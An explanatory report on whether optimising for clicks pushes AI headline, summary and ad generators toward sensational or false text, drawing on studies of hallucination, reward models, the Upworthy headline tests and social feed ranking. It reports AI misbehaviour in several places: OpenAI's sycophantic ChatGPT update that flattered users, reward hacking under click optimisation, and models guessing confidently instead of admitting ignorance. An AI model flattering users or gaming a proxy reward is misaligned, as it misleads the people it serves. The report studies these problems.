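# Do engagement incentives make AI features invent sensational claims?

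## How clicks can shape what an AI feature writes

An AI feature in Google's Discover news feed gave an Ars Technica article the headline "Steam Machine price revealed". Android Authority pointed out that the article did not reveal the price. Companies often judge short texts like this by whether people click them. Does judging them that way favour falsehoods, especially dramatic, negative ones?

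Besides headlines, AI features write summaries, notifications and suggested prompts, which are searches or questions that a product offers for the user to tap. Engagement is user activity that a product can measure, such as clicks, comments, shares, time spent and return visits. For a short text, the usual measure is the click-through rate (CTR), the number of clicks divided by the number of times the product showed the text.

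*Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) gives an example from Upworthy, a website that ran headline tests, randomly showing readers different headlines for the same article. A headline about what an execution costs got 19 clicks from 3,017 showings, a click-through rate (CTR) of 0.63%. Another, about innocent people on death row and ending in "But This?", got 26 clicks from 2,974 showings, or 0.87%. The second rate is 38% higher, but chance could easily produce a gap of seven clicks, so a company needs many such tests, or a far bigger audience, to learn much about wording.

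### Where the falsehoods come from

A confabulation, which most researchers call a hallucination, is a statement that an AI system presents as fact although its sources do not support it. Language models, which generate the text, produce confabulations even when clicks play no part.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace models' false statements to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns patterns from a large body of text. It can learn spelling this way, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, and a wrong date reads as fluently as the right one. The researchers prove that a model's rate of generating errors is, roughly, at least twice the rate at which it would misjudge statements if used to sort valid ones from invalid ones. One consequence is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly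 once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The second stage refines the model, often to reduce such errors, but most of the tests that developers try to do well on give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. When the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the lead author's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

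*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents this account alongside two others. One is a proof that every language model makes such errors on at least one possible input. The other is that human raters, whose judgements developers use in training, tend to prefer answers that agree with them. None of the three accounts involves clicks.

A feature that rewrites headlines has access to the article, so the relevant standard is faithfulness, meaning whether a generated text agrees with the source it summarises or refers to. Access to the source doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because models sometimes contradict their own input. Kalai and colleagues, for example, found that several models couldn't count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". In the Steam Machine case, shortening the headline may have been enough to cause the error. The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed*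 prints both versions. The original included a warning not to expect the price of a console, and the four-word rewrite had little room for it.

### False, negative and sensational

A text is sensational if it is worded or chosen to arouse strong feeling or curiosity, whether or not it is true. "Steam Machine price revealed" is false and arouses curiosity, but it isn't negative. A notification that a house down the road is on fire is negative and alarming, but may be accurate. A summary that gives the wrong opening hours for a library is false but dull. So evidence that people click on negative or teasing words doesn't show that they click on false claims.

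The best evidence for distinguishing unsourced material from errors comes from an experiment by Serra-Garcia (2026), in *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*. She hired 149 freelance writers to summarise scientific articles about cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate. Some could earn a $5 bonus if a reader then answered questions about the research correctly, others if a reader clicked to learn more. Another group wrote for sharing on social media. The bonus for clicks raised click rates from 20% to 25%, but the summaries lost about 0.6 accurate points each, out of roughly 5.5. The writers filled the gap with material that was not in the articles, often to make the research relatable. Statements that got the research wrong were rare and did not become more common. Serra-Garcia also gave the task to a language model, GPT-3.5, with instructions in place of bonuses. The results were similar but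 weaker, because the model kept closer to the source.

This is evidence against the view that anyone who chases clicks will start making things up. It is weaker evidence against the view that repeated selection for clicks would lead to fabrication, because the writers had one attempt at each article and knew that the purpose was to inform the public. Serra-Garcia also notes that hired professionals may feel less free to distort than people posting on their own accounts. Still, readers who saw the summaries written for clicks were more likely to believe, wrongly, that doctors officially recommend what the studies had only suggested. Most of those summaries would have passed a check that looked only for false statements.

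### Three routes from clicks to text

A feature is click-tuned if measured or predicted clicks on its text are used to train the model that writes it, to choose which text to show, or to decide which text to keep.

**Training the generator.** A company can use click data to change the model that writes the text. Often it first builds a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which text people will prefer or click. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the procedure for advertisements. The reward model gives each text a score r, and the probability that text a beats text b depends only on the difference between their scores:

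P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

The developers trained the reward model to score ad texts, using pairs in which one text had performed better. They then adjusted the generator to write texts with higher scores. They penalized it for moving away from the model they had started from, and for length, because its texts tended to get longer and longer. Predicting the winner is hard, and the reward model picked it in about 57% of pairs it had not seen before, compared with 50% by chance. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese retailer Alibaba, describes a method that also trains on pairs of ads and gives more weight to pairs with a large and well-established difference in CTR.

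This kind of training can greatly change wording. *From What Works to Why It Works* reports that ordinary training on headline tests raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. Sudhir, presenting the same approach, reports 10 to 25 times as many clickbait phrases. Both figures measure sensational wording, not whether the headlines were true.

**Choosing among candidates.** Without changing the generator, a company can have it write several candidate texts for each item and show the one that the reward model scores highest. This method is called best-of-N selection, or rejection sampling, where N is the number of candidates. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, has picked email subject lines by predicted clicks.

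An A/B test shows two versions of a product to two random groups of users. Suppose a team tests two sets of instructions for its AI headline writer and keeps the set with the higher click-through rate (CTR). If one set happens to produce bolder, less accurate headlines, and these draw more clicks, that set stays. The company could truthfully say that nobody trained a model on clicks, which makes the effect hard to detect from outside. This is probably also the easiest way for clicks to influence an AI feature by accident, since many companies use A/B tests to decide almost everything about a product.

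OpenAI has described a similar decision, though it involved flattery rather than falsehood. In April 2025 it updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off. The company launched it because the A/B test, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, looked good. It began to withdraw the update three days later. Training had also contributed to the sycophancy, since the update included a new reward signal based on the same kind of thumbs ratings.

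### The arithmetic of selection

Selecting texts for predicted clicks can increase the share of false claims users see, even if the generator's accuracy stays the same. Suppose that 2% of the candidates a generator writes are false, and that a false candidate always beats a true one on predicted clicks. With one candidate per item, 2% of the texts shown are false. With four, users see a true text only when all four are true, which happens 0.98⁴ = 92.2% of the time, so 7.8% of the texts shown are false. With sixteen, the false share is 27.6%.

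If clicks are unrelated to falsehood, the share of false texts shown stays at 2% however many candidates there are. If false candidates always got fewer clicks than true ones, a system choosing among four would show a false text only when all four were false, about once in six million items. Selection by clicks can therefore lower the share of false texts as well as raise it.

These figures assume that each candidate is true or false independently of the others. This assumption favors the hypothesis, because the same generator writes all the candidates from the same article, and a confusing article may well make all of them false. If an article's candidates were always all true or all false, selecting among them would not affect how often the selected one is false.

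A more general formula drops the assumption that false texts always win. Let f be the original false share and w the relative weight that selection gives to false texts, so that w = 1 means no preference. The false share after selection is

f' = fw / (1 − f + fw)

If 20 of 1,000 candidates are false and w = 4, the false ones count as 80 out of 1,060, which raises their share from 2% to about 7.5%. If a product showed texts in proportion to their clicks and false ones drew 38% more, w would be 1.38 and the false share would rise only to 2.7%. Best-of-N selection takes the top score however narrow the margin, so a slight but reliable advantage in clicks can have the effect of a large one, though an unreliable reward model weakens this effect.

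The same formula applies to training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard result for a model that maximises reward, subject to a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Training multiplies the original probability of each text by e^(λr), where r is the text's score and λ grows as the penalty shrinks. If every false text scored d points above every true one, w would equal e^(λd), so doubling λ would square w. A weight of 4 would become 16, and the false share would rise from 7.5% to 24.6%.

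The calculation is cruder for A/B tests, because they choose between whole versions. Suppose one version writes false headlines 2% of the time and the other 5%. If the second version wins, the false share is now 5%, even if that version won because of the tone of its accurate headlines.

### Clicks as a stand-in

The general idea is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after central banks had tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had tracked it. In most cases, the measures stopped tracking inflation once they became targets. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) applies the law to clicks, which companies count because they can't directly observe what users like.

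*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms, following earlier work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and each has a plausible version for headlines:

- Regressional: the measure and the goal don't match perfectly, so the top scorer is partly a beneficiary of scoring errors. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the item.
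- Extremal: the relationship changes at the extremes. Among ordinary headlines the more clickable one may simply be clearer, while the most clickable headline imaginable may promise something the article doesn't contain.
- Causal: news of a disaster draws clicks because a disaster has happened, and a headline worded as if one had happened can draw the clicks without the disaster.
- Adversarial: somebody games the measure on purpose, for instance a publisher who writes for the ranking system.

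The damage depends on how common extreme errors are in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the goal plus some error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, so extreme ones are very rare, the law is very weak. If extreme errors are common enough (technically, if the error has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's), then among the top-scoring items a higher score goes with a worse result. For headlines, a few false ones that draw vastly more clicks than any true headline could would therefore matter more than a slightly higher average for false headlines.

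Selecting outputs by an imperfect score doesn't necessarily do harm. Khalaf and colleagues prove that for best-of-N and similar methods, as selection gets stronger, true quality must keep rising, keep falling, or change direction exactly once. When quality falls, the result isn't necessarily a sensational falsehood. In the Facebook work, training could reliably raise the reward score, but after a certain number of training steps the ads became irrelevant or repetitive.

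### What the hypothesis needs

For clicks to fill a feature with dramatic falsehoods, four things have to hold at once:

1. The generator produces some dramatic falsehoods.
2. People click them more than the accurate alternatives.
3. The system uses those clicks, whether in training, in choosing among candidates or in deciding which version to keep.
4. No check removes the falsehoods before users see them.

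Each case covers a different link between clicks and what an AI feature writes. Upworthy's tests measured which headlines people clicked, but humans wrote those headlines, so the tests aren't evidence about AI generators. Nextdoor used clicks to choose its subject lines. Google's Discover headlines show that false claims got past whatever checks there were, but not whether clicks played a part.

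## Upworthy's headline tests: which words drew more clicks

The surviving records of Upworthy's headline tests cover 2013 to 2015. The site's staff looked for videos and articles they thought deserved a bigger audience and repackaged them. Editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, and the site tested the most promising few.

*The Upworthy Research Archive, a time series of 32,487 experiments* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes how Upworthy ran these tests. When a browser loaded a page, the site's software randomly picked one of the competing "packages", each a headline with an image, and showed it as a suggestion for what to read next. The site ran one test at a time. Editors watched the clicks on a dashboard, stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough, and chose a version to publish across the site. They usually chose the winner, but they could pick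 a different version.

*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reproduces a test of headlines about fracking in New York. "New York's Last Chance To Preserve Its Water Supply" got 15 clicks from 2,675 showings, a click-through rate of 0.56%. The winning headline, in which Yoko Ono was the only thing standing between New York and "Catastrophic Gas Fracking", got 34 clicks from 2,734 showings, or 1.24%. That claim was presumably an exaggeration, but Upworthy's records contain only the showings and clicks for each headline, with no judgement of whether it was true.

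After Upworthy merged with another publisher, Good Worldwide, in 2017, the merged company shared the test records with researchers. The archive covers 32,487 tests, 150,817 packages and about 538 million showings. Matias and colleagues first released only 4,873 of the tests, which other researchers could use to form hypotheses. A team could get the main set of 22,743 tests only after a journal had accepted its analysis plan, a procedure known as a registered report. This makes it much harder to keep trying different analyses until one produces a positive result.

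### What a negative word was worth

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) followed that procedure in *Negativity drives online news consumption*. They predicted in advance that negative words would raise clicks and positive words would lower them. Many of the 22,743 tests varied only the image. After dropping tests without competing headlines, they had 12,448 tests with 53,699 headlines, which received about 205 million showings and 2.8 million clicks.

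They counted emotional words with a standard dictionary, which lists 744 negative words (such as "wrong" and "bad") and 620 positive ones (such as "love" and "pretty"). A word switched sides if "not" or another negation came just before it, so "not happy" counted as negative. They then modelled θ, the probability of a click on headline j in test i:

logit(θ_ij) = α + α_i + β₁ · Positive_ij + β₂ · Negative_ij + controls

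Logit means the logarithm of the odds, and Positive and Negative are the shares of a headline's words on the positive and negative word lists. The term α_i accounts for how interesting the story was in itself. The controls were the headline's length, its complexity and how long Upworthy had been running tests.

Both predictions held. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the CTR by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%, in relative terms. The average CTR was 1.39%, so one negative word would raise clicks from 139 to about 142 per 10,000 showings. LMU's *A new take on an old adage* (2023), a press release from the Munich university where one of the lead authors works, misstates this as a rise "from around 1.4 to 2.3 percent", which would be an increase of about 65%.

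By the standard formula, a single test would have to show each headline roughly two million times to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small. A typical Upworthy package was shown about 3,600 times. The pattern appears only when someone pools thousands of tests, as a company does when it trains a model on its click records.

Upworthy randomised whole headlines, not single words. An editor who put "awful" into a headline usually changed other things too, and the model adjusts for only a few of them. The 2.3% therefore applies to headlines that contain negative words, and it's somewhat less certain that the words themselves caused the extra clicks.

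### Fear, anger and moral words

Robertson and colleagues used a second dictionary to look at separate emotions. A one-standard-deviation increase in sadness words raised the odds of a click by 0.7%, while the same increase lowered them by 0.7% for fear words and 0.9% for joy words. Anger words had no clear effect, though the data couldn't rule out a small one. The team had predicted that fear and anger would both attract clicks.

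Each standard deviation increase in moral language lowered clicks by about 2.4%, while the same increase in negative language raised them by 1.5%. Negative words also raised clicks less in headlines that contained moral words.

The result for fear is some evidence against the idea that clicks favour alarming falsehoods, since an invented threat would probably be full of fear words. But the dictionary's fear scores correlated only weakly with people's own ratings of the headlines (0.29, and 0.22 for anger), so the analysis may have missed many frightening headlines that used ordinary words. In an exploratory analysis, combinations of emotions that the researchers label outrage and disapproval were associated with more clicks.

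Studies of sharing tend to find that fear and anger increase it, and *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) reports that users were 1.91 times more likely to share links to negative articles. Robertson and colleagues suggest that sharing differs from clicking because clicking is private, whereas people who share a story also show others which group they belong to and what they stand for. If that's right, a company that tuned a feature on shares could end up with angrier text than one that tuned it on clicks.

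### Negativity about other groups

Who a negative headline is about seems to matter more than the negativity itself. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, analysed 43,932 Upworthy headlines for negative language and for language about group identities. Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3%, identity language alone by 5.9%, and the two together by 9.9%, close to the sum of the separate effects. (The 4.3% is for headlines with negative language as a whole, so it isn't directly comparable with 2.3% per word.)

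Negativity about an out-group, a group the reader doesn't belong to, raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about the reader's own group. Those increases would raise a click-through rate of 1.39% to about 1.59% and 1.41%. A model trained on such clicks could learn to mention a group and portray it negatively, often without stating anything false, by choosing which true detail to put in the headline.

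### Vagueness, questions and plain words

Upworthy was famous for "curiosity gap" headlines, which hold back the point of the story. Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether this works, and Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) offer an explanation in *When curiosity gaps backfire*. They scored headlines for concreteness, using people's ratings of individual words. "Tomato" gets the maximum of 5 and "idea" gets 1.62, while names of people, places and organisations all count as 5.

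Across 8,977 tests, headlines with a middling concreteness score drew the most clicks. The more concrete headlines did better in the vaguest 8.7% of tests, while the vaguer ones did better in the most concrete 50.9%. At the concrete extreme, the study's model predicts a click-through rate of 1.17% for a vaguer headline and 1.06% for a more concrete one.

An AI feature that rewrites an accurate, specific headline probably starts near the concrete end. There, it would get more clicks by leaving out details, and it could do so without inventing anything. However, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias acknowledge that Upworthy's readers may have liked vague headlines more than most readers do.

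Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, found that some clickbait habits lost clicks. Headlines with a question mark, for example, tended to get fewer clicks than versions without one. But when they asked Qwen3-8B, a small open language model with no training on click data, which headline a reader would click, it tended to choose the ones with question marks. So a company that only instructs a model to write clickable headlines may get stereotypical clickbait, which can draw fewer clicks than plain headlines.

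*Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) compared 24,333 pairs of headlines, each pair for the same story. It also found that negative words helped, but found no clear effect of positive words. Its coefficient implies that a headline with a negative word beats an otherwise matched headline without one about 54.5% of the time. Words like "I" and "my" did slightly better, at about 56%. All the wording features together predicted the winner in only 54.4% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

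*Reading dies in complexity* (Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers, 2024) analysed 7,371 headline tests that the Washington Post ran in 2021 and 2022, along with Upworthy's. Simpler headlines, with more common words and an easier style, got more clicks at both. The effects were small. Differences in simplicity correlated with differences in click-through rate at 0.055 for the Post and 0.022 for Upworthy. The paper argues that at the Post's scale, even a 1% difference could mean tens of thousands of extra reads. A company that tuned its headlines on clicks could therefore see some of them become clearer, which would make it harder to notice if others were becoming misleading.

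### Do the findings hold up?

In about 2023, two outside researchers noticed that in some tests, Upworthy had shown some headlines more often than others, by a wider margin than chance would explain. Matias (2024), who co-leads the archive, says the probable cause was Upworthy's cache, a service that stores copies of pages to cope with heavy traffic. The cache seems to have served everybody a page with one headline until that copy expired, then done the same with the next headline. One headline might then have run in the morning and its rival in the afternoon, to different readers. Upworthy's staff believed that their audience changed a lot from day to day, depending on which article was spreading on social media.

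The fault affected 7,004 tests from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014, or 22% of the archive. In *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive* (2024), Matias, Munger and colleagues advise researchers to treat these tests as not randomised and to leave them out of any analysis of cause and effect. Seven teams that had published such analyses reran them without the suspect tests, and none of their findings changed materially. The new results of Robertson and colleagues, and those of Gligorić and colleagues, were nearly identical to the originals. That isn't very surprising, because a cache wouldn't systematically favour negative headlines, and removing a fifth of so many tests is unlikely to overturn a finding.

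More seriously, the findings may not apply outside Upworthy. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* draws on more than 150,000 headline tests from 398 news platforms, roughly twelve times as many tests as Robertson and colleagues analysed. On average, negative language had no effect. The effect varied sharply between platforms, and neither the platforms' content nor their structure explained why.

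Five further experiments, with 8,369 participants, suggest that readers' response to negative language depends on their goals. People looking for credible information saw it as a sign of attempted manipulation and engaged less. For people looking for enjoyment, it could add to the appeal. Upworthy's readers mostly arrived through links on social media, so many were probably looking for enjoyment.

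On this evidence, the 2.3% figure probably describes Upworthy's audience rather than news readers in general, and it may have changed over time even for that audience. Headlines that Upworthy tested later drew far fewer clicks, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that Upworthy's style worked best while it was new. A company that wanted to know whether negative wording increases engagement with its own AI feature would have to look at its own tests.

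### Teaching a model what people click

Counting words explains little about which headline wins, but a language model can learn much more from the same records. Ye and colleagues wanted to improve on Upworthy's routine, which showed weak headlines as often as strong ones until an editor ended the test. News goes stale within a day or two, so showing weak headlines wastes some of the short time a story is fresh.

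Their method, LOLA, starts with a language model they trained on past tests to predict a headline's CTR. Alone, the model picked the best headline in 46.9% of tests, which had about four headlines each. GPT-4, given instructions but no such training, did so in about 38%, and GPT-3.5 did no better than chance. LOLA then treats each prediction like a small batch of real results, so a predicted CTR of 1% might count as 10 clicks in 1,000 showings. It shows each new visitor the headline with the highest plausible CTR, which is the current estimate plus a margin that shrinks as showings accumulate. If the model overrated a headline, real clicks soon bring the estimate down.

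In simulations on Upworthy's data, LOLA got 8–9% more clicks than the test-then-publish routine when there were few visitors, and 4–5% more when there were many. Gains of that size would tempt most publishers. LOLA also removes the step where an Upworthy editor looked at the results and could choose a headline other than the winner.

Jung and An took the prediction step further, testing models on 2,892 pairs of headlines with a clear winner. All the pairs came from a later period than the training data, and none came from the faulty period. Qwen3-8B picked the winner in 53.7% of pairs before they trained it on clicks and 86.5% afterward. Claude Opus 5.5, a far stronger model but without that training, got 72.1%. Even a model with 0.6 billion parameters, about a thirteenth the size of Qwen3-8B, reached 83.2% after training. This task is easier than LOLA's because it leaves out close calls.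 When the trained Qwen3-8B had to pick the best headline in a whole test, it succeeded 46.1% of the time, about as often as LOLA's model.

So a publisher with a few years of test records can cheaply build a reward model that predicts its readers' clicks better than a leading general-purpose model does. It's much less clear what such a model has learned. Jung and An compared the model's choices with seven headline features, including length, digits and question marks, but none of the seven concerns accuracy.

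### From Upworthy's editors to AI generators

Readers see the headline before the article and usually can't tell whether the headline is true. Its truth can therefore affect their decision to click only through its plausibility or what they already know. If "catastrophic" draws clicks in an accurate headline, it will probably draw about as many in a plausible false one. This is the best reason to think the Upworthy results are relevant to false claims, and it implies that a headline being false has little effect on clicks, not that it increases them.

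False headlines could still have an indirect advantage, because a writer who is free to invent things has more headlines to choose from. For a dull story, the accurate options may all be dull. Upworthy's tests can't show how large this advantage is. People who knew the story wrote the candidates, and editors decided which ones to test, so outright inventions were probably rare. Checking the headlines for accuracy now would be hard, since the archive includes the opening lines of articles but not their full text.

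Best-of-N selection would turn a small average preference for negative words into a somewhat larger one, but usually not an overwhelming one. If one in five of a generator's candidates contained a negative word and all were otherwise equally appealing, a system that reliably picked the most clickable of eight would show a negative one 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸), even if the advantage were only 2.3%. But real candidates also differ in other ways that affect clicks. The headline with Yoko Ono got more than twice the CTR of the one about the water supply, and a 2.3% advantage would seldom decide the outcome when other differences are that large.

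Training the generator can amplify a preference much more, since it applies the same pressure across thousands of stories. Upworthy's tests give no evidence that readers wanted nearly as many "shocking" headlines as ordinary training produced in *From What Works to Why It Works*.

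## Feed ranking on social platforms: what engagement targets promoted

A social media feed selects from hundreds of posts on any subject, rather than from a few headlines for one story as Upworthy's software did. The big platforms rank those posts mostly by predicted engagement. They have done this for years, so there is far more evidence about feeds than about AI features.

### How a feed scores a post

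For each post, a model predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first:

score = w_like · P(like) + w_reply · P(reply) + w_share · P(share) + …

Twitter's algorithm used ten predictions of user engagement in April 2023, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. One was the chance that a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes.

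The platform picks the weights, and they can decide the order on their own. Here are two invented posts, with the responses a model might predict from every 100 people who see them:

| Post | Likes | Replies | Score if a reply counts as 1 like | Score if a reply counts as 27 likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic's new opening hours | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 23.5 |
| A rant calling cyclists parasites | 4 | 2 | 6 | 58 |

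The rant ranks above the clinic post once a reply counts for more than four likes. The weight of 27 is realistic, since X (formerly Twitter) has weighted predicted replies up to 27 times as heavily as predicted likes, according to *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026).

The formula has no term for truth, so true and false posts alike rank higher when the model predicts that people will respond to them.

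### Repairing the click

Platforms learned early that ranking by clicks promotes misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 YouTube switched the main target of its recommendations from clicks to watch time, the minutes people spend on a video. Suppose a video with a misleading title gets 10 clicks per 100 showings and viewers leave after half a minute, while one with an honest title gets 4 clicks and viewers stay for five minutes. The misleading video gets more clicks but only 5 minutes of total watch time, compared with 20 for the honest one, so ranking by watch time favors the honest video.

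Facebook made a similar fix in 2014, when it began to consider how long people spent reading an article after clicking, since someone who came straight back had probably been disappointed. In 2016 it added a model that recognised typical clickbait headlines, meaning ones that withheld key information or exaggerated, and it ranked those posts lower.

Measuring reading or watch time penalises titles that promise something the content doesn't deliver. An article titled "Steam Machine price revealed" would probably do badly on reading time, because readers who wanted the price wouldn't find it. But a gripping video full of false claims would do well if its title described it accurately.

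Time spent also had problems as a target. Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook declined through 2017 even as people watched more, and staff eventually concluded that video and other professional content was probably part of the reason. Facebook changed its target again in response.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, describes the change using leaked internal documents. Facebook measured "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) in points. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30. Facebook then applied multipliers based on how the people knew each other.

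Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find it more valuable. The documents also show that the company was worried about falling engagement. In tests that August, time spent declined, as predicted, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to one memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant ones. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse.

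Facebook's new ranking gave a comment points whether it was kind or insulting. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post listing things that white people are "guilty of saying". It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He said the ranking also rewarded junk science and disturbing news. In Poland, one party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but "you use what works".

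These sources had reasons to overstate the effect. BuzzFeed's traffic had just fallen 13%, and a political party may find it convenient to blame an algorithm for its own tone.

The evidence about falsehoods is better, because it comes from Facebook's own tests. One part of the new ranking, "downstream MSI", raised a post if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that weakening this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook weakened it for those posts in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, a team leader, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but, by her account, didn't want to launch it if it materially reduced MSI.

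### What Twitter ranked high and what users wanted

Some people choose to follow angry accounts, so their feeds could be angry even without algorithmic ranking. To isolate the ranking's effect, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users in February 2023: the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets mixed together in random order, rated the emotions in each tweet, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

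The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much the ratings typically vary). They also expressed more sadness (0.22), anxiety (0.23) and hostility toward a political out-group (0.24). Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75.

Overall, users liked the ranked tweets very slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the newest political tweets, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, even though it selected political tweets they liked less.

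Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted, and kept the top ten. These were less angry and hostile. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking tweets by what users say they want may therefore do little to reduce falsehoods about people they dislike. The audit didn't check whether the tweets were true.

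Replies may explain part of the gap. Epstein and colleagues compared the values that 715 X users said they held with the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to share their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to go against them (−0.15). People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well. Their replies matched poorly, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because people reply to argue. If so, giving replies a heavy weight would fill a feed with posts the user objects to. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement in the study, so this explanation rests on little data, and Epstein and colleagues say it still needs a causal test.

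X's ranking also changes whose posts people see. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared ranked and chronological feeds in 2023. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed, and posts from political activists 27% more often. Editors had therefore probably reviewed fewer of the claims people saw in the ranked feed, although these figures don't measure accuracy.

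### False news and retweets

The best-known evidence about false claims comes from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), which traced about 126,000 retweet chains on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, all spreading claims that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false chains routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. False claims were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers adjusted for the original poster's followers, activity and account age.

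Novelty may be the reason. The false claims differed more than the true ones from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. Anyone who is free to make things up can easily produce novel claims.

The study measured what people retweeted rather than what Twitter's feed algorithm showed them. Twitter introduced that algorithm only in 2016, after most of the study period. Automated accounts didn't explain the result either, since they spread true and false claims about equally.

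A ranking algorithm trained on retweets could still learn the preference for false posts. If a feed showed posts in proportion to their retweets, a 70% retweet advantage for false posts would make w equal to 1.7 in the selection formula given earlier, and their share of the feed would rise from 2% to about 3.4%.

Fact-checkers tend to investigate claims that are already attracting attention, which could distort the comparison. To test this, Vosoughi and colleagues had three students check a second sample of 13,240 chains that no fact-checker had covered, and the results were nearly identical. Each chain starts from a single tweet, so one story can set off many chains. True stories were more likely than false ones to set off over 1,000, so comparing single chains understates how far the biggest true stories travelled.

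### The 2020 election experiments

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from an engagement-ranked feed to a chronological one for three months during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but a larger share of what they saw came from untrustworthy sources. This is the opposite of what we would expect if engagement ranking promoted falsehoods.

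Facebook's ranking showed people more uncivil posts but less content from untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed did. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that the chronological feed reduced uncivil posts on Facebook by 43%. Content from untrustworthy sources made up about 2.6% of Facebook feeds, and the chronological feed increased it by 68.8%, which would bring it to roughly 4.4%. On Instagram, it increased by 22.1% from a base of 1.3%.

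One reason is that Facebook didn't rank by engagement alone. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* explains that the algorithm also demoted sources that repeatedly shared misinformation, and that a chronological feed removes this penalty along with the rest of the ranking. The experiment compared the full algorithm with a chronological feed, so it can't show what engagement ranking would do without the penalty.

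The experiment's timing also matters. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Facebook made 63 emergency changes to its ranking around the election, some of them to limit false claims of voter fraud. In a separate dataset, they found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% during this period. The ranked feed in the experiment had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, so the emergency changes could account for a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Even if the full 24% reduction applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranking would still have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed (1 − 0.591/0.76). This figure is rough because the two studies defined "untrustworthy" differently.

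Another experiment in the same project removed reshared posts from people's feeds. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, which fits the warnings about reshares in Facebook's internal memos. But users also saw much less reliable news and ended up knowing less about current events.

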